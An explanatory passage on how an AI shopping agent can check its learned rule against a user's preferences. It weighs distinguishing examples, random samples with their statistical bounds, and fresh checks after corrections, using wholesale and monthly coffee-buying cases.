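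### A mixed check

An agent can use distinguishing examples to separate the rival readings it knows about, random cases to look for readings it doesn't know about, and fresh cases after every correction to test what it learned.

Distinguishing examples should come first, because they take the fewest questions. But relying on them alone is risky if the user's real preference isn't among the candidate readings. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose moral preferences didn't fit the kind of rule the software was trying to learn. The worse the fit, the worse the software's chosen questions did compared with random ones.

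If a sample of 60 reveals a mismatch and the agent corrects its rule, agreement on all 60 afterwards doesn't bring the bound on the mismatch rate down to 5%, because the agent has changed its rule to fit those cases. The agent needs a new random sample for that, in addition to the few neighbouring cases that test the correction itself.

Random cases can also catch uneven verdicts if the agent compares the user's answers with the verdicts it would act on. They can catch factual errors only if the user sees evidence that doesn't come from the agent's summary, such as the certifier's entry or the inspector's report. A user can't read 60 inspection reports, so the agent might attach the original evidence to a few cases and have someone else audit the rest.

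A wholesaler may find it worthwhile to give 300 random verdicts for a 1% bound. Someone who buys one kilo of coffee a month won't answer nearly that many, and six random cases would leave a bound of 39%. That shopper gets more from two distinguishing examples and a couple of fresh cases after any correction. The agent could then add one random coffee to each monthly order, alternating between coffees it accepts and ones it leaves out. After a year with no mismatch or rule change, the six cases from each list would still leave a bound of 39% on that list, but the shopper would have had twelve chances to notice something that neither the shopper nor the agent had thought to ask about.
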